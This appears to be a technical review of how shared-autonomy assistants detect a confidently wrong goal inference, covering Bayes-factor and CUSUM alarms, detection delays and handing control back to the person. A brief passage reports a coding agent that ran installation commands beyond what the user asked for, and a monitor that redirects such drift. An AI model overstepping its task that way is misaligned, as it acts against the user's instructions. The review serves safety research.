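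In that last mode, the researchers coded the answers of 18 of the 24 players as following the robot. Ten described pressing keys at random, compared with one when they steered without help, and eight described doing very little, compared with none. The recorded key presses also changed direction much less. Giving up control was sensible here, since the assistant popped far more bubbles than the players did alone. But an assistant that estimated β from random key presses could raise a false alarm, and one that waited for corrections from a passive player would receive none.

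Aronson and Short's other experiment comes closer to testing a confidently wrong goal. Thirty people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two cups of sweets, while the assistance pulled the arm towards three points that were not above either cup. When they shared control equally with the assistance, people picked up a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Those who had struggled then tried a slower arm that gave their input 80% of the weight, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Every participant succeeded at least once, and success rates rose with practice.

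People can therefore overcome wrong help, but the way they did it makes their corrections harder to interpret. Several participants looked for a position where their own input balanced the unwanted pull, then let the arm descend. One reported that the arm was often so well placed that they no longer needed to touch the joystick. At that point, the person had stopped correcting the assistant even though it was still aiming at the wrong goals. Others began by moving the arm to see how it responded. These movements had nothing to do with a goal but could look like objections.

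The assistant also shouldn't treat silence as consent. With the invented rates of 5% and 60%, a step without a push is 2.4 times as likely if the guessed goal is right, so five silent steps multiply the odds that it is right by about 76. That update is reasonable for someone who would have pushed against a wrong guess. If the person has given up or can't push, silence is equally likely either way and the odds shouldn't change. This applies to the person in Du and colleagues' grid who waits beside a blocked goal, and a sip-and-puff user may have no way to object except through the device they steer with. A safer rule would lower the assistant's confidence after a push, but raise it after silence only if the assistant has seen this person object when help goes wrong.

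Evidence from programming suggests that people often fix an agent's work without rejecting it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied how novice software engineering students intervened when they used generative AI. Of the 149 classifiable interventions, 51.0% modified the output, 28.2% refined the prompt, 13.4% asked for clarification and 7.4% rejected the output. An alarm that responded only to rejection would have missed more than nine in ten of these interventions. But many of the ones it missed were probably about details. Nearly two-thirds of the modifications concerned how well the output fitted the engineering task, so treating every edit as a sign of a wrong goal would cause many false alarms.

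Users also undo some of an agent's work after the agent has finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits, the saved versions of a project. Developers delete code for many reasons, so the other 56% doesn't measure how often the agent had the wrong goal. But an agent that reads only the user's messages may miss a lot of what the user reverses.

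A falling number of corrections is hard to interpret for the same reason. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts explicit corrections and gives gentler nudges less weight, on the hypothesis that stronger coding agents need fewer of both. Its users are simulated, and it separately checks whether they preserve the original users' intentions. Real people could also make fewer corrections because they have learned to work around the agent or no longer expect corrections to change what it does.

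*Wink* (2026) reduces this dependence on the user. Its monitor compares a coding agent's actions with the user's instructions and redirects the agent when it drifts. Its developers tested it in a production environment that supports thousands of programmers. Such a monitor could have caught the agent that ran installation commands when the user wanted a README file changed, even if the user had been away from the screen. The monitor needs an explicit instruction, which a person walking silently towards C has not given.

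## Whether the alarm comes before the harm

Every signal described so far takes several observations to develop, and the assistant can do harm in the meantime. An alarm is the assistant's decision that none of its candidate goals explains the person's actions. An alarm is false if one of those goals does explain them. The detection delay is the number of observations between the start of the mismatch and the alarm. The point of no return is the first act of help that the person cannot undo. In Du and colleagues' grid, where the person cannot move blocks, this happens when the assistant moves a block onto the goal.

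Counting everything in observations, the alarm is in time if

start of the mismatch + detection delay < point of no return

The person also has to keep acting until the alarm has enough observations. If wrong help stops them after four moves, an alarm that needs ten moves will never go off.

The same condition applies to a car approaching an intersection, where the point of no return is the last place the car can still stop. In the U-turn scenario that Nakamura and Bansal simulated, the autonomous car travels at 21 metres per second and can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, so it needs about 22 metres to stop. With confidence estimation, the car detects the danger 52.46 metres before the stop line, which leaves about 30 metres to spare. Without confidence estimation, it detects the danger at 10.49 metres, which is too late. In their other scenario, a driver runs a stop sign, and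 the car detects the danger at 47.8 metres with confidence estimation and 5.83 metres without it. These are only two cases, and the researchers tuned the lowest β by hand to make both safe.

### The delay in the room

Suppose the assistant in the room fixes β at 1, starts to pursue A once its posterior on A passes 95%, and runs a separate alarm. The person moves towards C every time.

| Event | Move at which it happens |
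|---|---|
| The posterior on A passes 95% | 4 |
| The probability that β = 0 passes 90%, having started at 50% | 5 |
| The Bayes factor for random behaviour against the whole list reaches 20 | 8 |
| The Bayes factor for random behaviour against goal A reaches 20 | 10 |
| The probability that β = 0 passes 90%, having started at 1% | 20 |

All four alarms come after the assistant has started to help with A. They are all too late if the assistant's first act is to put a block on C. But if it spends six moves clearing a path to A and does nothing irreversible until move 11, three of the four come in time.

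The starting probability for β = 0 makes the largest difference. A designer who believes the list of goals is nearly always complete might reasonably choose 1%, but the assistant would then take four times as long to detect an incomplete list.

### Best-case and worst-case time to learn

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, showed how to calculate such delays before a robot interacts with anyone. They treat the learner as a dynamical system, the kind of model engineers use to describe a moving vehicle. Its state combines the person's position with the robot's current estimate, and its input is the person's action. Each action changes the person's position and, through Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate.

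Finding how soon the robot could be 90% sure of something then means finding how soon the system could reach a state in which the estimate is at least 0.9. Control theory already has methods for this, which work backwards in time from the target states. Bajcsy and colleagues call the result the time to learn. The best case assumes that the person acts to inform the robot as quickly as possible, and the worst case assumes that they delay its learning as long as possible. A person free to do anything to delay the robot could abandon their goal altogether, so the worst case can exclude actions that are too improbable under the true goal.

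In the room, the probability of β = 0 can rise from an even prior to 90% in four moves at best, three towards C and one towards B. Someone who simply walks to C needs five. No behaviour could set off this alarm before the point in the table where the posterior on A passes 95%.

Bajcsy and colleagues applied the worst-case calculation to a simulated car turning left at an intersection, where an oncoming driver may go straight or also turn left. The car starts with a plan that is safe for both possibilities, then switches to a plan for only one at the branch time. The researchers calculated the longest the car could take to become 90% sure of each goal if the driver took only actions with a probability of at least 27% under that goal, and set the branch time to the longer of the two. They compared this with a fixed branch time of 0.33 seconds, which allowed only three or four observations,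 and with a plan that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

| Branch time | Car's starting belief | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| 0.33 seconds | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Worst-case time to learn | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
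| Worst-case time to learn | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Worst-case time to learn | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

The figures are averages, and a negative gap means a collision. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre even when the car started with the wrong belief, and the car still got closer to its goal than with the plan that never branched. But the standard deviations of the gaps, 0.77 to 0.88 metres, exceed the averages, so some runs may still have ended in a collision. The fixed time is also a weak baseline, because the researchers included it to show what an uninformed choice can do.

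This calculation helps when the true goal is on the list and the robot only needs time to identify it. If the oncoming driver had a goal that wasn't on the list, the car would wait for the worst-case time and still have plans only for the two listed goals.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a missing goal. A simulated robot in a bookshop assumes that a person is walking to the door, and considers two values of β, 0 and 1. The researchers calculated the shortest time in which the robot could become 90% confident that β = 0 if the person is doing something else. When the robot starts out considering both values equally likely, this time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. The robot observes the person every 0.4545 seconds, so it needs two to six observations. At the modelled speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person walks between about 0.5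 and 1.6 metres in that time. Detection could take much longer with a real person, who isn't trying to expose the robot's mistake.

The delay depended on the surroundings. In the open space near the door, a person can walk directly away from the door, which quickly shows that the robot is wrong. In a cramped corner, every move that avoids a collision could be the start of a route to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore advise robots to be more cautious around people in constrained spaces. An assistant has particular reason to follow this advice, since a person needs help most when boxed in by obstacles, which is also when they can reveal least about where they want to go.

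As in the room, the best-case time increased with the robot's initial trust in its model. A similar effect appeared when a robot learned how much a person cared about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching a goal. If it started with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person mainly cared about the goal. If it started with 0.25, it could learn any other weight in less than 2.2 seconds.

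### How often the alarm is false

Lowering the alarm's threshold shortens the delay, but the assistant then abandons correct guesses more often. Sequential testing, which assesses evidence as it arrives, puts a limit on how often this happens.

The Bayes factor against goal A can be thought of as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on every move that the person is behaving randomly, at odds set by the model of someone who wants A. If that model is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is no more than 50%. In general,

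P(Bayes factor ever reaches c, if the tested model is right) ≤ 1/c

Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the assistant checks after every move of a very long session. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee under such repeated checking.

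The guarantee applies to one model at a time. The Bayes factor against the whole list reaches 20 two moves earlier than the one against A, but its 5% limit is an average over people who want A and people who want B. For those who want A, the limit could be as high as 10%. If the assistant instead waits until the Bayes factor for random behaviour is at least 20 against every listed goal, the limit is 5% whichever listed goal the person has. In the room, this happens at move 10.

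A similar limit explains the effect of the prior. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), the chance that the odds against a correct model ever reach some value is at most the starting odds divided by that value. A 90% probability for β = 0 corresponds to odds of 9, so the limit on false alarms is 11% when starting from even odds and about 0.1% when starting from a probability of 1%. In return for the 15 extra moves in the room, the limit is about 100 times stricter. Raising the threshold would have had the same effect, so a designer who combines a small prior with a high threshold adds the same protection, and the delay it causes, twice.

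All these limits assume that β is right for the person. Suppose someone wants A but acts with β = 0.5, and the assistant tests goal A with β = 1. In a long enough session, the chance of a false alarm is then above 85% instead of below 5%. The designer can restore the 5% limit for this person by requiring random behaviour to beat goal A at both values of β. But the alarm for someone walking to C then takes 37 moves instead of ten, because a clumsier person's moves are harder to distinguish from random ones.

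### An alarm that never comes

Polson and colleagues also show how long the alarm takes when the tested model is wrong. On average, the delay is approximately

log(threshold) / average growth of the log Bayes factor per observation

The log Bayes factor grows at a rate equal to the KL divergence of the tested model from the person's behaviour minus that of the alternative explanation. For the person walking to C, the divergence is 1.41 for goal A and 1.10 for random behaviour, so the log Bayes factor grows by 0.31 per move. It reaches the alarm threshold of log 20 after 9.7 moves, so the alarm goes off at move 10.

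The log Bayes factor can also fall over time. For the person who wants D and divides their moves between A and C, it falls by an average of 0.19 per move, and the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is less than 1%. Someone who really wants A would set off the alarm more often than that, so the test is more likely to flag a correct guess than this wrong one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the alternative describes the person worse than the model under test does.

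Even when the alarm does come, it can come much later than average. Polson and colleagues simulated a test of whether a coin was fair, using a coin that landed heads 65% of the time. With a threshold of 20, the formula predicts an average of 65.6 tosses before the alarm. The simulated average was 68.2, with a standard deviation of 53.2. A designer who needs the alarm before a particular moment should therefore allow much more time than the average.

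### Changes midway

If the person takes ten steps towards A and then turns towards C, a Bayes factor computed over every move from the start reaches 20 only after 33 moves towards C. Those moves must first offset the early evidence for A.

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, prevents old evidence in favour of the model from accumulating. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

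M(now) = L × max(M(before), 1)

L is the probability of the latest move under random behaviour divided by its probability under goal A. Whenever the previous total is below 1, the calculation restarts from 1. The ten steps towards A therefore don't delay the alarm, which goes off ten moves after the turn.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee against false alarms. CUSUM can raise an alarm at every new observation, so a false one becomes almost certain in a long enough session. Shin and colleagues instead prove a lower limit on the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. The table compares the two guarantees in the room.

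| Threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, single test | Average moves before a false alarm, CUSUM | Moves towards C before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 10% | At least 10 | 8 |
| 20 | At most 5% | At least 20 | 10 |
| 100 | At most 1% | At least 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 23 |

(The last column counts from the first move for the single test and from the change for CUSUM.)

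A threshold of 20 is reasonable for a single test but could be poor for CUSUM, where the guarantee allows a false alarm every 20 moves on average. Shin and colleagues note that the guarantee can be very conservative, so the real interval may be much longer. Raising the threshold to 1,000 delays detection by only 13 more moves, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The extra delay is worth accepting in a session of several hundred moves, but the alarm would come too late if the assistant will block the goal at move 12.

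The assistant can detect changes and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It runs a separate test from each possible starting move and gives later tests less initial weight, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Shin and colleagues warn that later changes then take longer to detect. For example, if the test that starts at move j has a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) and the threshold is 20, the assistant needs 26 more moves to detect a change that comes after ten moves, and 40 more to detect one that comes after 100.

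### Moving the point of no return

The designer can also give the alarm more time by postponing irreversible help. In the room, an assistant that did nothing irreversible for the first ten moves would catch the walk towards C. But someone who wanted A would have to wait ten moves for that help.

Requiring positive evidence for A would have fewer drawbacks. The assistant could hold back irreversible help until goal A explains the moves 20 times as well as random behaviour does. Someone walking straight to A meets this condition after five moves, and someone walking to C never does. But someone who wants D would still meet it after about 16 moves, and the assistant could then give irreversible help towards the wrong goal.

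Some vehicle motion planners also delay commitment. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023), a robot's first actions must be the same for every possible intent of the person, and its plans can diverge only when it expects to know which intent is right. In two simulated driving scenarios, this planner kept failures below 1%. A planner that always acted on the most likely intent failed significantly more often, including in cases where the first observations favoured the wrong intent. A planner that assumed it would never learn the intent was also safe, but drove less efficiently.

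The difficulty is deciding how long to wait. Peters and colleagues estimate when the robot's entropy will fall below a threshold. If the assistant already assigns 99.98% to A, its entropy is low from the start and the plans diverge almost at once. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (Taş, Hauser and Stiller, 2018) describes a method that likewise postpones decisions when uncertainty is high. A confidently wrong posterior would therefore make both methods stop waiting, just as it makes the uncertainty-based switching rule turn off the fallback. A fixed branch time is less elegant, but a mistaken belief cannot shorten it, and *RACP* (2024) found that one in the middle of the planning horizon performed nearly as well as an oracle that knew the person's intent.

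*Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use probabilities. In its example, a spacecraft can't see which landing sites are safe until it gets close, so it follows a path that keeps as many sites as possible within reach for as long as possible. The method identifies the decision points after which the spacecraft can no longer reach one of the sites. It also limits total fuel use, so that the spacecraft doesn't use all its fuel to keep its options open. The researchers demonstrated the method by planning paths for a simulated quadcopter with four possible targets.

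An assistant could use the same calculation to order its work. It would start with acts that leave every goal reachable, such as clearing a block from a shared path, and leave acts that close off a goal until last. This protects the person even when the posterior is confidently wrong about which listed goal they want. To protect a goal that isn't on the list, the assistant would have to preserve access to places in general, including those it has no reason to think anyone wants. It could also start with help the person can reverse, such as holding a door open instead of moving a heavy block, so that they could undo a mistake even if the alarm never went off.

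## Handing control back when confidence is low

A timely alarm is useful only if the assistant then changes what it does. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), by Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, describes a method that does this for people who steer a robot arm by remote control, called Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA). When none of the intents the robot knows explains the person's steering, it stops helping and leaves the person in full control, rather than switching to empowerment.

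### A confidence value for each intent

In CASA, an intent is a cost function, a formula that scores how badly a movement serves some purpose. For reaching a cup, the cost could be the distance to the cup, added up along the path. For pouring, the robot can learn the cost from demonstrations. The robot estimates β separately for each intent:

β = t · k / [2 · (λ + excess cost)]

excess cost = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best complete path

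Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can act. The excess cost is how much the person's steering has wasted if this intent is correct. It tends to grow during a movement, and the t in the numerator corrects for that. λ comes from a prior that favours low values of β, and it keeps β finite when someone steers perfectly.

The robot picks the most likely intent, works out the best action for it, and blends that action with the person's command:

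motion = α · (person's command) + (1 − α) · (best action for the intent)

α = min(1, 1/β)

The person has full control when β is 1 or less, half the control when β is 2, and a quarter when β is 4. CASA uses the same kind of flag as Bobu and colleagues. When β is below a threshold ε for every intent, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a new cost function from them and adds it to its list.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 3 and λ is 15. Someone who steers perfectly towards a known goal has no excess cost, so β is t/10. The robot starts to help after ten steps and has three-quarters of the control by step 40. If instead every step adds 3 units of excess cost under every known intent, β never reaches 0.5 and the robot never interferes.

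The protection is weaker for someone who changes course. If a person steers perfectly towards the known goal for 40 steps and then turns towards an unlisted one, with each later step adding 3 units of excess cost, they need 30 more steps to regain full control. This is because the early steps still count in the estimate, as they did in the Bayes factor computed from the first move. A calculation that restarts, like CUSUM, would shorten the delay.

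The formula also depends on the units of cost. If λ is small, doubling every cost roughly halves β, so a β of 1 means little until the designer has chosen a suitable scale. Choosing a scale is harder when one intent's cost is a sum of distances and another's is the output of a neural network.

### Certain belief, low confidence

Zurek and colleagues compared belief and confidence on the same movement. A simulated arm followed the best path to a red goal, while the robot knew only a green goal and a purple one. Belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, because normalised belief reflects only how well the goals fit relative to each other, even when both fit poorly. Confidence, β, stayed low enough for both goals that CASA would have left the user in full control.

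They also calculated what would happen under a rule based on belief:

robot's share = (n · P(most likely intent) − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of known intents. The robot's share is 0 when all the intents are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain, so this rule would have taken all control away from the user. (The paper prints the expression as the user's share, but its text describes the robot's.) Zurek and colleagues add that any other rule based only on the belief would also have tried to help with the wrong goal.

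This is direct evidence that β can reveal an error that the posterior does not show. However, it comes from one ideal path that nobody steered, and a real person would have added noise and reacted to the robot's help.

### Eleven people at a keyboard

The researchers then ran a user study, also in simulation because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Eleven people used a keyboard to steer the arm in three tasks: reaching a goal the robot knew, reaching a goal it didn't know, and pouring from a cup when the robot knew neither the skill nor the location. They did each task with CASA, without assistance, and with policy blending, in which the robot's share of control grows as the arm approaches the predicted goal.

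Participants saw a reference path before each task. The researchers measured error by how far the arm departed from that path and effort by the number of key presses.

| Task | CASA compared with policy blending | CASA compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | About equal | Less effort (p < 0.0001) and less error (p = 0.0013) |
| Unknown goal and unknown skill, analysed together | Less effort (p = 0.0005) and less error (p = 0.005) | About equal |

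In both unknown tasks, the right path passed near the green goal, so policy blending helped with that goal and people had to steer against it. CASA avoided this problem but still did not help people do what they wanted. Before the robot learned the new intents, participants rated every method poorly on these tasks for how well it understood what they wanted, how much effort it saved them and how useful it was.

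The "about equal" result rests on non-inferiority tests, which check whether one method is worse than another by more than some margin. The researchers seem to have taken the margins from the data instead of fixing them in advance. With only 11 people, the tests could also have missed a moderate disadvantage for CASA.

Smoothness was a misleading measure of how well the robot helped in the pouring task. The arm moved more smoothly with policy blending than with the other methods, apparently because the robot forced people to the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring.

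Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. Afterwards, CASA reduced effort in both tasks compared with no assistance. It also made the pouring movements smoother (p = 0.0054), but it did not reduce error or smooth the movement in the simpler task of reaching the unknown goal. CASA therefore gave real help with an unlisted goal only after the person had performed the task several times without help.

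Zurek and colleagues warn that CASA may mistake very noisy input toward a known goal for a sign of a new goal. It would then prompt the operator for demonstrations they might struggle to give. The study did not test this, since most participants had a technical background and a keyboard is easier to use than the joystick of a real arm.

### Asking the person

CASA's request for demonstrations works as an open question, since the person can show the robot anything. A question about listed goals can repeat the original mistake. Suppose the assistant in the room is 99.98% sure that the person wants A and asks them to confirm. If they say no and the only other candidate is B, the assistant uses Bayes' rule and assigns all the probability to B, even if the person wants neither, so they need to be able to answer "something else".

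The assistant also needs a reason to ask. A question is worthwhile when

P(guess is wrong) × cost of wrong help > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant is 99.98% sure of a person's goal. Even if wrong help wastes 1,000 steps, as a blocked goal roughly does in Du and colleagues' grid, a question would save only 0.2 steps on average by the assistant's own estimate (0.02% of 1,000), so it won't ask if asking takes one step. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot has the same weakness because it asks only when entropy is high. A low β or a failed test of fit would be a better trigger.

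Another approach is to ask every time. CASPER, as described in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), proposes a task and carries it out only after the user confirms. This protects the user even when the robot is confidently wrong, but it interrupts them often. Fu and colleagues compared CASPER with their own system and found that CASPER often inferred the wrong task, so users had to override it until it found the right one. Users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

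In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues also warn that explicit communication can hurt collaboration, and that people get frustrated when a robot treats them as an oracle for answering its questions. Some people can't easily answer such questions. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* points out that natural language is not a workable interface for many disabled users.

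Even when a person tells a robot the correct goal, the robot may be bad at carrying it out. In the study by Fu and colleagues, participants told another system, SAPS, their goal aloud. They still reported that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last.

A robot can also reveal its guess without asking. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot arm that moves to make its inferred goal obvious, even when several objects lie in similar directions. In user studies, people understood the robot's guess better and needed less effort to control the arm. The arm helps most strongly when its confidence is high, so a confidently wrong guess would produce strong movement towards the wrong object. But the person could probably see the mistake sooner and start to correct it.

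### Hedging across goals

An assistant can also hedge by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over its candidate goals. In Javdani and colleagues' version, hindsight optimisation, the robot calculates each cost as if it would learn the true goal immediately after acting. This assumption makes the calculation much easier. It also means the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants, since it expects to learn that anyway. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* uses the same kind of approximation.

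Hedging lets a robot help before it is sure of the goal, and it can prevent serious mistakes if the goal at risk is among those the robot is considering. In the table, a block stands in front of goal A, and the robot can either leave it there and clear a shared path, or push it onto B or C. The figures are made-up counts of the steps needed to reach the goal, with 1,000 used for a blocked goal.

| Assistant's action | If goal is A | If goal is B | If goal is C (unlisted) | Average at 50–50 | Average at 98% on A |
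|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the shared path | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Push the block onto B | 4 | 1,000 | 6 | 502 | 23.9 |
| Push the block onto C | 4 | 7 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Hedging protects B well, because even when the assistant is 98% sure of A, the small chance of blocking B makes the second action much worse than clearing the path. But the third action has the lowest average in both cases, because the average gives C no weight. An assistant that is careful about A and B therefore blocks a person who wants C.

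Estimating β alone would not fix this. It could return the posterior to 50–50, but the assistant would still push the block onto C. Zurek and colleagues also note that a robot planning by expected cost can still help with the wrong intent when the right one is missing.

Hedging is also only as reliable as the posterior it averages over. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* warns that an assistant can mislead itself by treating its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it has stood still so far, it may infer that the person has a goal they need no help with. The paper's assistant therefore infers the goal from what the person does and says, not from its own choices.

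### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems set the level of help in different ways. BRACE, from *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, learns from experience how much to help. VOSA, from *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, builds its list of goals from images taken by a camera on the robot's arm.

| System | What determines the robot's help | Would it detect an unlisted goal? |
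|---|---|---|
| BRACE | All the goal probabilities, plus the surroundings | No, since the probabilities always add up to one |
| VOSA | The user's steering and the distance to the best-scoring object | Sometimes, but not close to a listed object |
| CASPER | The user's confirmation of a proposed task | No, but the user can refuse the proposal |
| Fu and colleagues' system | A fixed 10% share once a goal passes 80% | Yes, if the user steers away from every listed goal |

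BRACE works well when the goal is on its list. Twelve people used it to steer a cursor and succeeded in 98.3% of trials, compared with 72.1% without help. The robot's share of control rose from about 0.28 to 0.74 as it became more confident about the goal.

The BRACE paper also offers a proof that the best level of help increases with certainty. But the proof defines certainty as

P(true goal) = c + (1 − c)/n

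where c runs from 0 to 1 and n is the number of listed goals. As c rises, the robot becomes surer of the right goal. The result therefore does not cover a robot that becomes surer of a wrong one, where more help would do more harm. In the paper's simulated robot-arm task, the target was always one of three listed bins, so that experiment could not show what happens when it is missing. One useful safeguard is that the cursor display highlighted the goal BRACE had inferred, so a user could at least see a wrong guess.

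VOSA gives each object a score that doesn't depend on the other objects:

score = 0.3 × agreement with the user's steering + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

These scores can all be low at once because they don't have to add up to one. However, distance affects them more than steering does. When the user gives a full-strength command, an object right beside the gripper scores 0.7 if they steer at right angles to it, and still scores 0.4 if they steer directly away.

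In an experiment with a real robot arm, 18 people had to grasp an object behind two others. One version of the assistance used the same scoring formula, but its list contained only the two objects in front. People did significantly worse with it than when steering unaided. They rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61 unaided, and nobody preferred this version. One participant said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop" as it alternated between the two listed objects. People could still overpower it because its share of control was capped at 80%.

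VOSA found the third object with its camera, and frustration fell to 2.11. This is a good remedy for objects the designer forgot to list, but it doesn't help with a goal the camera can't detect as an object, such as pouring in a particular way.

Fu and colleagues' system most resembles CASA, since it returns full control when no goal fits and then learns from what the person does. In one scene, the robot had no suitable skills, so people steered it through the whole task on their first attempt. A language model used recordings of their steering to write new skills, and by the third attempt every trial succeeded. The system improves on CASA by not requiring separate demonstrations. Some of the gain in success may have come from practice, though, because people repeated these tasks only with this system.

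Both systems rely on the person being able to finish the task alone. That is reasonable for someone with a joystick and a working arm, but handing back control would not help the person in Du and colleagues' grid, who already fully controls their own movements and still cannot move the block.

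## Reopening the empowerment fallback

When a person can't finish a task alone, the assistant has to keep helping after it stops relying on its guess about their goal. NOPA, the household assistant from Puig and colleagues, adjusts its help to how certain it is of the person's goal. In simulated apartments, it watches someone do a chore such as setting a table and tries to help them finish sooner.

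### How NOPA helps when it is unsure

A neural network compares the apartment's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps. NOPA drops a goal when the person does something that isn't in the plan predicted for it. When no goals remain, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.

NOPA then scores the subgoals in these plans, such as having a plate on the kitchen table:

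value = p · max(person's steps − helper's steps, 0) − helper's steps − w · (extra change to the apartment)

Here p is the share of the current goals that involve the subgoal, and w is a fixed weight. Suppose the person would need 20 steps to get the plates to the kitchen table and NOPA would need 8. If all 20 goals involve the kitchen table, the value is 12 − 8 = 4 before the last term. If half involve the coffee table instead, the value is 6 − 8 = −2, so NOPA doesn't guess. It can still hand the plates to the person, which helps with either table. The last term gives it a reason to put back objects that turn out not to be needed.

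In 100 test episodes, NOPA saved more time than every other method except an assistant that knew the goal. It also did best of the three methods tested with ten people playing the person being helped. A baseline labelled "Empowerment" saved little time, and Puig and colleagues conclude that effective help requires goal inference. But that baseline picks 20 goals at random at every step and pursues their most common subgoal, without measuring what the person can reach, so its poor result is only weak evidence against empowerment.

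NOPA has no protection against a confidently wrong posterior. If all 20 goals share the same wrong subgoal, p is 1 and NOPA helps with it at full strength. If the person then does something that none of the 20 plans includes, that effectively rules out every candidate, but NOPA only samples 20 more goals from the same network, without checking them against the person's earlier actions. If the person stands still beside a blocked goal, the apartment doesn't change, so any new goals come from the same distribution as before.

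The tests could not reveal this problem because all 661 possible goals came from five types of chore included in the network's training data. A designer could use NOPA's rejections as a warning by counting how often the person's actions eliminate all 20 goals at once.

### Three ways to connect detection to the fallback

A designer could connect a sign of misfit to the empowerment fallback in at least three ways. The rules and figures below come from an analysis of how such assistants should behave, not from an experiment.

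Joint inference leaves the switching rule as it is and changes only the posterior. The assistant estimates the goal and β together, and the rule becomes:

fallback on while, for every goal, Σ P(goal, β | actions) < p

The sum runs over the values of β. When β falls, the goal posterior flattens and the fallback turns on without a separate alarm, but the posterior can flatten too slowly. Suppose the person in the room takes ten steps towards A and then heads for C, and the assistant considers β values of 0 and 1 without smoothing. The probability of A stays above 95% for 13 moves, so the fallback turns on only at the 14th, whereas a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 20 takes ten moves. If the assistant starts with a strong prior on A, or considers no value of β near zero, the fallback may not turn on at all.

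An override leaves the posterior alone and adds an alarm:

fallback on while the top probability < p, or while the alarm is on

alarm on when, for every listed goal, P(recent actions | no listed goal) ≥ c · P(recent actions | goal, β)

The model for "no listed goal" can be random behaviour or something more specific. Corrective input can also turn the alarm on. An override can trigger quickly even when the posterior for A is 99.98%, but it can't detect a wrong goal that fits the person's behaviour well. It also needs its own rule for turning off, since the posterior for A stays near 100% throughout.

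Weighting replaces the switch with a gradual change. It extends the reward that Du and colleagues use:

R = R_original + m · R_goal + (1 − m) · c_emp · E_human

R_goal rewards progress towards the inferred goal, and m is the model confidence, from 0 to 1. For example, m could be the probability that β has its normal value rather than 0. As m falls, the assistant gives more weight to empowerment.

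Choosing c_emp is difficult because it has to convert between E_human, which is in bits, and R_goal, which might be in steps. In the lunar-landing simulations, Du and colleagues searched values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. That value has no special meaning in another task. If c_emp is too low, the assistant keeps working towards the wrong goal even when m is small. If it is too high, the assistant may give up a correct goal after a slight loss of confidence.

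### What happens at a blocked goal

Suppose the assistant is 98% confident that the person wants goal A, but it is wrong. It has just pushed a block onto the person's real goal. The person walks up to the block and waits.

None of the three rules can use this waiting unless the assistant counts it as an action and a person who wanted A would rarely do it. The score that Fisac and colleagues use for walking doesn't meet the second condition. It penalises distance but not time, so standing still scores as well as a step towards A. With five possible actions (four directions and waiting) and β = 1, the model gives waiting a probability of 42% if the goal is A, compared with 20% under random behaviour, so every wait would count in favour of A.

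A penalty of one unit per time step lowers the probability of waiting under A from 42% to 21%, which is almost the same as under random behaviour, so waiting would barely help the assistant distinguish the two. At β = 3, the probability falls to 4.7%, so each wait is about 4.2 times as likely under random behaviour as under A. The table uses this penalty and β = 3, and assumes that A and B predict waiting equally well and that the assistant starts with a 1% probability that β is 0.

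| Rule | When the assistant turns to empowerment |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based switching with β fixed at 3 | Never |
| Joint inference with a 95% threshold | Second wait |
| Override with a CUSUM threshold of 20 | Third wait |
| Weighting with c_emp = 1 | Fourth wait |
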